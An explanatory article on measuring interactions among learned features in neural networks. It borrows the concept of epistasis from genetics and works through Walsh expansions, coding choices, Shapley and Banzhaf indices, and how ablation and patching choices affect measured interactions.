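# How far pairwise interactions explain what neural networks learn: lessons from epistasis research

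## What it means for features to interact, in genes and in networks

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers called activations through a series of layers. During training, some units in those lists, or some directions (fixed mixtures of units), come to respond to recognisable properties of the input, such as a city name, a line of computer code or a tone of praise. Researchers call these units and directions learned features, and they try to explain a network by finding its features and measuring what each one contributes to the output. But features often interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the state of another. Adding up their separate effects then gives wrong predictions for combinations.

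Geneticists have studied the same problem for more than a century under the name epistasis, which means that the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations the organism carries. Both fields need to know how large the interacting groups are. Even a large system can be measured if single and pair effects account for nearly everything, but if groups of three, four or more have substantial effects of their own, there are soon too many effects to measure.

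### Switches, masks and readouts

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", to illustrate interaction in a language model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Each of the six words is a switch, meaning anything a test can set to one of two states. Here the experimenter either keeps the word or replaces it with a blank token. A mask is one setting of all the switches. For each mask, the experimenter records one number, the readout, which here is the model's raw score (its logit) for "positive". Blanking only "never" leaves a sentence in which the acting fails to impress, and the score turns from positive to negative.

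Some invented numbers show what happens with both words:

| | "fails" present | "fails" blanked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" present | +3 | −1 |
| "never" blanked | −2 | +2 |

With "fails" present, adding "never" raises the score by 5. With "fails" blanked, adding "never" lowers it by 3. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, 5 − (−3) = 8. Written out for any two switches, with y for the readout and 1 and 0 for on and off, it is

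y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0).

This is zero if the two effects simply add. The example also shows how scoring words one at a time can mislead. Blanking "never" from the full sentence lowers the score by 5 points and blanking "fails" lowers it by 4, so both words look strongly positive. Adding these effects predicts a drop of 9 when both are blanked, but the score drops by only 1. Kang and colleagues report that standard methods, which give each word one score, do assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

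In a network, the switches are features or components instead of words. To find features, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) take the 16 strongest SAE features on a prompt, subtract the contributions of some of them, hold the rest of the activation fixed, and run the remaining layers. Removing contributions this way is called ablation. A similar method, patching, replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a different input.

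Interactions inside networks can be very large. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, ablated single rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model trained on genome sequences, and measured the rise in its loss, or prediction error. Ablating one row raised the loss by 0.0218 and ablating another raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400, so the interaction was 2.0118, almost the whole effect. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small text model, the interaction went the other way. Ablating one row raised the loss by 287.2% and ablating another raised it by 2.2%, but ablating both raised it by only 2.1%, so the second ablation cancelled almost all the damage from the first.

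### Higher orders, and the case for stopping at pairs

With three switches, the interaction between two of them may depend on the third. Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2013), in *Should evolutionary geneticists worry about higher-order epistasis?*, reprint the melting temperatures of all eight versions of a bird enzyme, lysozyme, that three mutations can produce. In the original protein, a mutation at position 91 raises the melting temperature by 3.6 degrees and one at position 55 lowers it by 2.7. Adding these effects predicts a rise of 0.9 degrees, but the two mutations together raise it by 0.6, so their interaction is −0.3. When position 40 is also mutated, the same calculation gives +0.3. That change of 0.6 degrees is a third-order interaction, which single effects and fixed pair effects cannot reproduce. Averaging the pair interaction over both versions of position 40 gives zero.

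In general, the order of an interaction is the number of switches in an effect that does not reduce to effects of fewer switches. A pairwise model keeps a constant, the single effects and the pair effects, and drops everything above second order:

readout ≈ a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where each x is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off, and the last sum runs over all pairs.

Stopping at pairs is attractive mostly because it keeps the number of coefficients small. Sixteen switches have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 masks, and a model that allows every order of interaction needs as many coefficients. The pairwise model needs 1 + 16 + 120 = 137, so Ma and colleagues could fit one to each prompt using 256 measured masks and keep another 128 to check its predictions. Including all the triples would add 560 coefficients, too many for 256 measurements to determine without extra assumptions. With 100 switches,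 the pairwise model has 5,051 coefficients, and there are more than 10³⁰ masks.

Geneticists face the same counts, and their experiments are slower. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* points out that estimating one interaction among n mutations requires measurements on 2ⁿ genotypes, and that both the labour and the estimation error grow with n. Data on high-order interactions may therefore be scarce as much because they are hard to measure as because they are rare. An investigator needs to know the residual beyond pairs, which is the share of the readout's variance over masks that the best possible pairwise model leaves unexplained.

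### From Bateson to the higher-order question

The British geneticist William Bateson had introduced the word epistasis by 1909 to describe crosses whose results no single gene could explain. In one of them, Bateson and Reginald Punnett crossed white-flowered peas and got purple offspring. Crossing those offspring with each other gave purple and white flowers in a ratio of 9 to 7. *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders* gives the modern explanation: two enzymes work one after the other to make the purple pigment, and a plant that lacks either has white flowers. Each enzyme works in three quarters of the second generation, so both work in 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of it. If the enzymes are treated as switches, the readout is 1 when both work and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

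Ronald Fisher, a founder of statistical genetics, borrowed the idea in 1918 for traits that vary by degrees, such as height. He used "epistacy" to mean any departure from additive effects across a population. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* argues that the two meanings then blurred into one word, to nobody's benefit. Bateson's epistasis is one gene blocking another in a particular cross, while Fisher's is an average that depends on which genotypes are common and on the scale of measurement. Two genes can therefore work in a single pathway and still show little statistical interaction. Research on networks has inherited the ambiguity. "These features interact" may describe a mechanism or a statistical departure from additive effects, and the difference-of-differences calculation alone establishes only the second.

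For most of the twentieth century, geneticists studied pairwise interactions and generally assumed that higher-order interactions were unimportant in nature. Weinreich and colleagues tested this assumption on the 14 published systems in which someone had measured every combination of a set of mutations. They describe epistasis informally as "our surprise at the phenotype when mutations are combined". In almost every system, higher-order coefficients were on average at least as large as pairwise ones, and they concluded that evolutionary biologists should worry about higher-order interactions. In one system, five mutations to a bacterial enzyme together raise antibiotic resistance about 100,000-fold. The mutations can accumulate along 120 different paths, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. When Weinreich and colleagues removed successive orders of interaction from the data,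 the number of paths with rising resistance at every step changed by roughly similar amounts each time.

That evidence is limited because the method needs complete data, which confined it to small sets of mutations, and because Weinreich and colleagues did not determine how much measurement error could have contributed to the higher-order terms. Geneticists still disagree about how much higher-order interactions matter. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) find that models with no interactions above pairs explain most of the variance in 20 protein datasets. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* argues in reply that higher-order interactions remain critical in many of those datasets.

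### How far the analogy with genetics holds

Comparisons with genetics are already common among people who study neural networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likens ablating an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) to a genetic "knockout" experiment. The other terms correspond as follows.

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Mutation, present or absent | Switch: a word, feature or attention head |
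| Genotype | Mask |
| Phenotype, such as melting temperature | Readout |
| Wild type | Unmodified activation, with nothing ablated |
| Epistasis | Interaction |

Translating between genetics and networks can cause sign errors because the two fields usually start from opposite baselines. A geneticist usually writes the wild type as all zeros and adds mutations, whereas the unmodified network has every switch on and the experimenter removes features. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for every switch leaves a pairwise interaction unchanged but reverses the sign of a third-order one.

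Apart from the bookkeeping, the analogy between genes and networks is weak in several places. One is measurement noise, which is less of a problem in networks. Two measurements of the same protein variant differ, and some variants are usually missing; Park and colleagues accepted datasets with as few as 40% of the possible variants. A computation can be repeated almost perfectly. Because the cancellation in SmolLM2 looked like a programming error, Tzanakakis and colleagues measured all six conditions again with independently written code and got the same values. A shift of 0.6 degrees in a melting temperature might be experimental error, but a shift of that relative size in a network's readout is normally real for the prompt in question. The remaining uncertainty comes from testing only some of the masks and prompts.

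A more serious difference is that the switches in a network depend partly on the researcher's choices. Position 55 of lysozyme exists whether or not anyone studies it, but an SAE feature exists because somebody trained a dictionary of a certain size on a certain layer. In manual work on circuits (groups of components that carry out a task), the analyst picks what to test, a choice that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls subjective. To measure how much this matters, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 SAE contributions with 16 mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same total, then repeated the test on the same network. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single effects left a median of 2.2% of the variance unexplained with the SAE features and 12.0% with the mixtures. The SAE features gave the lower figure in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The amount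 of interaction therefore depends on the choice of features as well as the network, and a study may find little of it partly because its features were well chosen. Geneticists have some of this problem too, since they decide which mutations to combine. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* cautions that researchers measured and published the known maps because they were "interesting".

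Genomes and neural networks also develop differently. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (Neher and Shraiman, 2011) describes evolution as selection, mutation, recombination and chance acting on a population of genotypes. When recombination is frequent and selection is weak, mating keeps reshuffling the genes, and selection favours a gene variant for its average effect across many genetic backgrounds. Gradient training adjusts all the weights of a single network together to reduce its error on examples. It does not shuffle features between networks, and apart from dropout, which blanks random units during training, it does not train a feature to work when half of the others are missing. Results on proteins can suggest what to measure in a network, but they are a poor basis for predicting what the measurements will show.

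### Three questions that share one vocabulary

Reports of "feature interactions" in networks answer at least three different questions, and a figure for one does not carry over to the others.

Parts of the input can interact to set the output, as in the film review. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, changed so that one answer was plainly right. The model chose that answer 8% of the time. Scoring each word separately pointed to "trolley" as the cause, but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. A search for interactions picked out a group of four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"). When Butler and colleagues replaced all four with synonyms, the failures nearly disappeared. Such a test changes only the words in the input,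 so it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

A separate question is how earlier features combine to determine a later one, as when a feature for "never" and a feature for "fails" jointly activate a feature for praise. *PolySAE* (2026) studies a related question with a modified SAE that allows products of features. For example, its "coffee" and "star" features together correspond to text about Starbucks, which neither represents alone. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, so the tool was not merely counting common phrases. But it describes how features combine within an activation. To show that two earlier features cause a later one, an experimenter would have to switch them off and measure how the later one changes.

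The remaining question, which Ma and colleagues and Tzanakakis and colleagues tested, is how features or components combine in their effect on behaviour. They can combine very differently from inputs. Suppose a network has one feature that responds only to the phrase "never fails". The two words then interact strongly, but ablating that feature has a single effect, which may simply add to the effects of other features. The opposite also happens. GPT-2, an early language model, has a well-studied circuit for working out which of two named people is receiving something, and several attention heads in it do the same job of supplying the name. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time gives the backup heads low scores because they take over only when an experimenter knocks out the main ones. The heads interact because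 they are redundant, even though the task needs only one of them to supply the name.

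## Splitting a function into orders of interaction

The coefficients of a pairwise model depend on how the investigator codes "on" and "off", and adding triples can change the coefficients of the singles and pairs. To measure how much of a readout comes from single effects, pairs and larger groups, the investigator needs to write the readout as a sum in which the orders do not overlap. Geneticists and network researchers both use the Walsh expansion for this, which computer scientists know as a Fourier transform for functions of on/off variables.

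### The Walsh expansion

Give each switch a value s, equal to +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off. With two switches, any readout has the form

f = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₁₂s₁s₂,

because four coefficients are enough to match four masks. With n switches there is one term for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of switches:

f(s) = Σ w_S ∏ sᵢ,

where the sum runs over all sets S and the product over the switches in S. The number w_S is the Walsh coefficient of the set, and its order is the number of switches in the set. To find it, multiply the readout of each mask by the product of the s values in S, then average over all the masks:

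w_S = (1/2ⁿ) Σ f(s) ∏ sᵢ.

The averaging picks out one coefficient because the products are uncorrelated. For example, multiplying s₁s₂ by s₂s₃ gives s₁s₃, since s₂ squared is always 1. s₁s₃ is +1 on half of the masks and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero. Multiplying the products for any two different sets also gives an average of zero.

The constant w₀ is the average readout, and w₁ is half the average effect of turning switch 1 on, taken over every setting of the other switches. The pair coefficient w₁₂ is a quarter of the difference of differences from the last section, again averaged over the other switches. In general, a coefficient of order k is an averaged kth-order difference divided by 2ᵏ. Geneticists call the averages before division background-averaged effects.

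Because the products are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the squared coefficients add up to the variance of the readout over all masks:

variance = Σ w_S², leaving out the constant.

The share of order k is the sum of the squared coefficients of that order divided by the variance. Deleting all terms above second order from the expansion gives the best pairwise model, and the residual beyond pairs is the combined share of the deleted terms.

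### A three-switch example

*A Primer for the Walsh transform* (Greene, 2023) gives a small invented data set with three switches and eight readouts that is easy to work by hand.

| | 2 off, 3 off | 2 on, 3 off | 2 off, 3 on | 2 on, 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 off | 100 | 115 | 113 | 129 |
| 1 on | 77 | 93 | 72 | 86 |

For switch 1, the readouts add up to 328 with the switch on and 457 with it off. Subtracting the second sum from the first and dividing by eight gives a coefficient of −16.125. For the pair of switches 1 and 3, the readouts add up to 373 over the four masks where the two switches agree and 412 over the four where they disagree, so the coefficient is −4.875. For the triple, the readouts add up to 391 over the masks with an odd number of switches on and 394 over those with an even number, so the coefficient is −0.375.

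| Set | Coefficient | Square | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.125 | 260.02 | 75.2% |
| 2 | +7.625 | 58.14 | 16.8% |
| 3 | +1.875 | 3.52 | 1.0% |
| 1, 2 | −0.125 | 0.02 | 0.005% |
| 1, 3 | −4.875 | 23.77 | 6.9% |
| 2, 3 | −0.125 | 0.02 | 0.005% |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.375 | 0.14 | 0.04% |

The squares add up to 345.61, which is the variance of the eight readouts. Single effects account for 93.1% of it, pairs for 6.9% and the triple for 0.04%. (Greene codes "on" as −1, which reverses the signs of the odd-order coefficients but leaves the shares alone.)

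Greene then runs an ordinary least-squares regression on the same eight numbers. The regression explains 93.07% of the variance with single effects only and 99.96% with pairs added, exactly as the coefficients imply. Greene advises that most investigators can skip the Walsh analysis and run a regression with interaction terms.

Interactions with a small overall share can still be important for one switch. On average, turning on switch 3 raises the readout by 3.75. But it raises the readout by 13 or 14 when switch 1 is off, and lowers it by 5 or 7 when switch 1 is on. Nearly all of the 6.9% share comes from this reversal.

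### Large effects can have small shares

In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) reanalyse measurements of the free energy of opening for four mutations in the Shaker potassium channel, a protein pore that opens to let ions through a cell membrane. The fourth-order effect is 19.07, while the background-averaged effects at each lower order average between 1.6 and 2.0 in size. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the fourth-order term dominates and that the four positions work as a cooperative unit.

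Converting the same figures to variance shares changes the ranking. Single effects account for 52% of the variance, pairs for 24%, triples for 5% and the fourth order for 19%. The ranking changes because an effect of order k is divided by 2ᵏ before squaring, which shrinks a single effect by a factor of 2 and a fourth-order effect by a factor of 16.

Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Predicting the quadruple mutant from the other 15 variants, assuming no fourth-order interaction, would give an error of 19.07. A third-order model fitted to all 16 variants spreads that error evenly and is off by only 1.19 on each. Variance shares are therefore useful for judging predictions over many masks, but they are a poor guide to one particular combination. Part of the dispute over how simple proteins are comes from this difference.

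### Two codings of one function

The 0/1 coding of the last section, which many biochemists use, gives reference-based coefficients: each is a difference measured from one starting state, with no averaging. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* illustrates the contrast with two mutations and a readout of 1 for the double mutant and 0 for everything else. In the 0/1 coding the function is just x₁x₂, a pure pair effect with no single effects. In the ±1 coding it is

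f = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂,

with single and pair effects of equal size. By variance, this function is two-thirds first order.

The joint ablation in DNABERT-2 follows nearly the same pattern. The interaction made up almost all of the joint effect, but it accounts for only 33% of the variance over the four masks. If a readout is nonzero only when three switches are all on, single-switch effects account for 3/7 of its variance, pairwise interactions for 3/7 and the three-way interaction for 1/7. A pairwise model therefore explains 86% of the variance.

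Although the coefficients differ, a least-squares fit gives the same predictions in both codings. Substituting x = (1 + s)/2 into x₁x₂ gives (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4, which has no terms above second order, and the reverse substitution adds no higher-order terms either. So every function that one coding can express with terms up to order K, the other can too. Least squares picks the function closest to the data, regardless of how it is written. Ma and colleagues checked this on 2,700 prompts, and their predictions from the two codings never differed by more than about 2 × 10⁻¹². The argument requires the model to include every term up to order K. If the investigator keeps a pair term but drops one of its single effects, the two codings no longer express the same functions.

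The two codings differ in how their coefficients change as higher-order terms are added. In Greene's data, the ±1 coefficient of switch 3 is 1.875 at every order. In the 0/1 coding, its fitted effect is 3.75 in the single-effects model, 13.75 in the pairwise model and 13 in the full model. The 0/1 coefficient of a single switch is its effect when all the other switches are off, and a model without interaction terms cannot represent an effect that depends on the other switches.

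With a 0/1 coding, an investigator can also estimate each effect as a difference from the reference state and then drop the higher orders. This shortcut does much worse than least squares. On Greene's data it gives single effects of −23, +15 and +13, and a model built from them leaves 24.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.9% for the least-squares fit. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* argues that Park and colleagues compared their own method with this shortcut, even though most of the original studies had used regression.

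The two codings give different predictions once the fit includes a sparsity penalty such as the lasso, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero according to their absolute size, and the coefficients differ between codings. In the double-mutant example, suppose the fit minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, with no penalty on the constant. In the ±1 coding, all three coefficients shrink from 0.25 to 0.20, and the model predicts 0.85 for the double mutant. In the 0/1 coding, the single effects stay at zero, the pair effect shrinks from 1 to 0.73, and the prediction is 0.80.

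Which coding is sparser depends on the function. A readout that is +1 when two switches agree and −1 when they disagree needs only one term in the ±1 coding, s₁s₂, but four in the 0/1 coding, 1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₁x₂. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* favours penalising reference-based coefficients when the readout is a biochemical quantity such as a binding energy, because most positions in a protein should not interact, but calls this speculation. Neither coding is an obvious default for network features, but an investigator can fit both and compare them on held-out masks.

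Geneticists also disagree about which coefficients describe a system better. Poelwijk and colleagues show that the biochemists' reference-based effects, background-averaged effects and regression coefficients are all weighted versions of one Walsh–Hadamard transform, and they prefer the averages. One of their examples is a protein domain called PDZ3, which binds a short peptide. A mutation in the peptide weakens binding by 2.22 kcal/mol in the original protein but strengthens it by 1.54 when the protein carries a certain other mutation. Averaged over all backgrounds, the peptide mutation strengthens binding by 0.41, so Poelwijk and colleagues do not regard it as a general determinant of binding. (Their three-mutation data split into 14.5% single effects, 80.4% pairs and 5.1% third order, almost the reverse of Greene's.)

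The argument against averaging is that the result depends on which positions the experimenter included, since adding a mutation to the set, or fixing one, changes all the averages. A biochemist may also want to know what a mutation does to the actual protein, and an average over backgrounds that never occur does not show this. Poelwijk and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that most variants in a complete set would probably be nonfunctional.

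### Masks that are not half on

The shares so far give every mask equal weight, which amounts to turning each switch on with probability one half. An experimenter may prefer masks that stay closer to the intact network, with each switch on with probability p = 0.9, say. Ma and colleagues prove a general rule for independent switches. The variance belonging to a set S of k switches is

[p(1 − p)]ᵏ × (average difference for S)²,

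where the average runs over backgrounds in which each remaining switch is on with probability p. At p = ½ the first factor is 1/4ᵏ, and the rule reduces to the squared Walsh coefficient.

Moving p away from one half shrinks high-order terms more than low-order ones, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest at one half. It also changes the average differences, because some backgrounds become common and others rare. In Greene's data at p = 0.9, single effects account for 98.0% of the variance and pairs for 2.0%. The average effect of switch 3 goes from +3.75 to −4.73, because switch 1 is usually on.

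Bateson's peas, with their two enzymes, have the same structure as the double-mutant example, and they show how much the pair share can depend on the population even when the biochemistry stays the same. If each enzyme works in a fraction p of the plants, the pair share is (1 − p)/(1 + p). It is one third when p is one half. In Bateson and Punnett's second generation, each enzyme worked in three quarters of the plants, so the pair share was one seventh. If each enzyme worked in only a tenth of the plants, the pair share would be 82%.

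Partial ablation also changes each order's share of the variance. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) replaces each on/off switch with a variable distributed uniformly between off and on, and uses the same polynomial for the values in between. The variance of a kth-order term is then the squared Walsh coefficient divided by 3ᵏ, so higher orders shrink most. Under this distribution, the single effects in Greene's data would account for 97.6% of the variance. A real network need not follow that polynomial between off and on, so the formula suggests the direction of the change but doesn't predict its size.

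A residual beyond pairs cannot be interpreted without knowing the distribution of masks used to measure it. Two studies that report residuals of 2% and 7% may have measured the same function with different mask distributions.

### Möbius coefficients and Shapley indices

Research on explaining model predictions borrows much of its vocabulary from cooperative game theory, in which the switches are players and the readout is the payoff to whichever players are on. The basic quantity there is the Möbius coefficient, or Harsanyi dividend:

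m_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S, f(T) is the readout with only the switches in T on, and |S| is the number of switches in S. This is the reference-based coefficient again, with everything off as the reference state. Grabisch and Labreuche derive the conversion to Walsh coefficients. With "on" as +1 it reads

w_S = Σ m_T / 2^|T|,

summed over every set T that contains S. One third-order Möbius coefficient therefore contributes an eighth of its value to the Walsh coefficients of all its subsets, singles and pairs included.

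Game theorists also have indices that average over backgrounds. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices are both weighted averages of the same differences. The probability p from the last few paragraphs gives a simple way to line them up. With the other switches on with probability p, the average difference for S is

Σ p^(|T|−|S|) m_T,

again over every T that contains S. Setting p = 0 leaves only the Möbius coefficient of S. Setting p = ½ gives the Banzhaf index, which is the Walsh coefficient multiplied by 2ᵏ and the same thing as the geneticists' background-averaged effect. The Shapley index is the average over all values of p from 0 to 1, a relation that *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) traces to an older formula by the game theorist Guillermo Owen. At p = 1 the result is what an experimenter measures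 by ablating switches from the intact network. For Greene's data the four choices give:

| Quantity | Other switches on with probability | Effect of switch 3 | Interaction of 1 and 3 | Interaction of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | +13 | −18 | +1 |
| Banzhaf (rescaled Walsh) | ½ | +3.75 | −19.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley | 0 to 1, evenly | +3.5 | −19.5 | −0.5 |
| Ablation from all on | 1 | −7 | −21 | −2 |

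The quantities differ even in sign in two of the columns, so anyone who reports that two features "interact positively" needs to specify which quantity they mean.

For a single switch, the Shapley index is the familiar Shapley value, which many explanation tools use to score words or features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes it as an average of all the Möbius terms that involve the switch, with weights inversely proportional to their order. In other words, it splits each interaction equally among its members. In Walsh terms the result is odder. Kang and colleagues derive a formula which, with "on" as +1, becomes

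Shapley value of i = 2 Σ w_S / |S|,

summed over the sets of odd size that contain i. Pair coefficients drop out completely. If the readout is s₁s₂, both switches have a Shapley value of zero, although together they determine everything. Third-order coefficients, meanwhile, do affect the scores of single switches.

Shapley values are therefore a poor basis for predicting readouts over random masks. They were designed instead to add up to the difference between the readouts with everything on and everything off. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, Kang and colleagues found that adding up Shapley values explained 20% of the variance over random masks, compared with 75% for Banzhaf values. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, predictions from Shapley values were worse than always guessing the average, while Banzhaf values still explained 66%.

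Some methods fit a model with Shapley weights, which favour masks with nearly all switches on or nearly all off. Under those weights, if one switch is on, the others are more likely to be on too. Ma and colleagues note that this makes the product terms correlated, so their squared coefficients do not add up to the variance. The fit still has an error, but it cannot be divided into shares for each order.

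### What the lower orders leave open

Small pairwise effects are not evidence that three-way effects are small. When two mutations have opposite interactions in two backgrounds, those interactions cancel when averaged over the backgrounds, and the whole effect appears at third order. *Walsh Coefficients and Circuits for Several Alleles* (Crona and Greene, 2024) gives the general form of this result, and the lysozyme mutations in the last section are one example.

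The point holds at every order because the terms are uncorrelated. For example, suppose we add 20 to those of Greene's eight readouts with an odd number of switches on and subtract 20 from the others. The average, the three single coefficients and the three pair coefficients stay exactly the same, so even measuring them perfectly couldn't distinguish the new data set from the original. But the residual beyond pairs rises from 0.04% to 53%.

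The missing information is the total variance. Subtracting the squared single and pair coefficients from it gives the remainder. This is simple arithmetic when all eight masks have been measured. With 16 switches and a few hundred sampled masks, the investigator must estimate both the coefficients and the remainder, so Ma and colleagues test each fitted model on masks that weren't used to fit it.

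## Choosing what to switch off and what to measure

The Walsh expansion splits any table of readouts into orders of interaction, however the experimenter produced the table. Its variance shares therefore describe one experiment on a network, and another experiment on the same network can give quite different shares. The experimenter chooses the units to switch, their replacement value, the size of the change, the prompts and the readout, and each choice can create or hide interaction.

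### The units

A computation can be additive in one set of units and interactive in another. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) demonstrates this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers (the type of network behind most language models), so the algorithm inside is known in advance. Two of the programs detect the letter A followed by the letter B. The compiled network has an internal variable for the completed pattern, and when the units include that variable, single effects predict the result perfectly. When Erramilli allowed only variables that exist before the network combines them, such as "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", single effects explained about half of the variance, and adding pairwise effects raised this to 100%.

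Coarse units can hide interactions in the same way. Switching off a whole layer gives a single effect that combines everything happening among its neurons, and individual neurons can matter a great deal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether short factual statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

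An SAE's dictionary never reproduces an activation exactly. Ma and colleagues leave the unreproduced part in place for every mask. If they instead rebuilt the activation from the selected features alone, the network would run on an approximation of its own activation even with every feature switched on. Two SAEs would also start from different activations, which would make their residuals hard to compare.

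### The replacement value

An experimenter who removes an attention head has to replace its output with something, because there is no equivalent of blanking a word, which leaves a sentence the network can still process. The usual replacements are zero, the head's mean output over a set of inputs, or its output on a different prompt, which is called resample ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation also removes the average, which later layers may depend on.

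Setting a component to zero is the simplest way to switch it off, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice, since there is no reason to expect a network to treat it as neutral. One of Erramilli's compiled programs has separate "true" and "false" variables, and one or the other is always on. Setting both to zero creates a state that never occurs in normal use, and the network's output then predicts the right answer worse than a constant guess would. Erramilli attributes this to the ablation rather than to what the variables do.

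The choice of replacement values can change a result substantially. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept the components of a circuit and replaced everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that counteracted the prediction. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on one band of inputs worked slightly better on that band than on others under resample ablation. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant in any model under mean ablation.

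Interactions also depend on the replacement value. For three groups of heads in GPT-2, Erramilli measured a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits when using means as replacements and 0.60 when using zeros. Means and resampled values gave more similar results in the one direct comparison available, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on pairs of early MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) in GPT-2 small. All six pairwise interactions kept their sign, although one changed in size by 46%.

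An interaction is a difference between differences, so each unit's replacement value should also be the same in every mask. If the experimenter draws a new random value each time, some of the apparent interaction will come from the random draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids this by drawing one value per head and using it both when the rest of the network is intact and when other heads are switched off.

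### Patching a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

When the replacement comes from another prompt, the experimenter also has to decide which run to start from. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Bob". The corrupted prompt has the same wording but uses three different names, so no name appears twice. Here a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, and M(a) and M(a′) are the outputs of one component on each.

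An experimenter can run the clean prompt and patch in a component's corrupted value, M(a′), to see how much the readout falls. Or they can run the corrupted prompt and restore the component's clean value, M(a), to see how much the readout rises. Both procedures are meant to measure the component's importance, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that their results differ by an interaction.

The component is one switch in this argument. The other is its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without going through the component. Transformers always have a bypass, because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries earlier results forward. With two switches there are four possible runs:

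| | Bypass clean | Bypass corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Component corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) |

Patching compares the two runs in the left-hand column, and restoring compares the two in the right-hand column. The gap between the two effects is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

which is the same calculation as for "never" and "fails". The patching effect equals the restoring effect plus INT.

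The gap between the effects of restoring and patching a head can be large. In one example from GPT-2 small, the readout is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Restoring one head that copies the correct name raises the readout by 2.58 on average, but patching it lowers the readout by only 0.29, so INT is −2.28. This head adds little when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt. In contrast, restoring a head that helps detect the repeated name raises the readout by 0.02, while patching it lowers the readout by 1.08. Its output is useful only if other heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name. Out of 144 heads, the name-copying head ranks 1st by restoring and 12th by patching, while the repetition head ranks 19th by restoring and 2nd by patching.

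Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of INT:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout, averaged over the region between the four runs, so it measures the curvature of the rest of the network's response. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the readout is z², whose second derivative is 2, and z starts at 0. If the component moves z by 1 and the bypass moves it by 3, the four readouts are 16, 1, 9 and 0. INT is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6, which equals 1 × 2 × 3. There is no interaction if either change is zero or if the response is a straight line between the runs.

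It follows that similar prompts should give small interactions, and the measurements agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models by each method and compared the rankings:

| Task and model | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Choosing the recipient's name, GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
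| Choosing the recipient's name, GPT-2 small | All names replaced, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Choosing the recipient's name, GPT-2 medium | All names replaced, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Picking a later year, GPT-2 XL | Start year changed to end in 01 | 0.10 |

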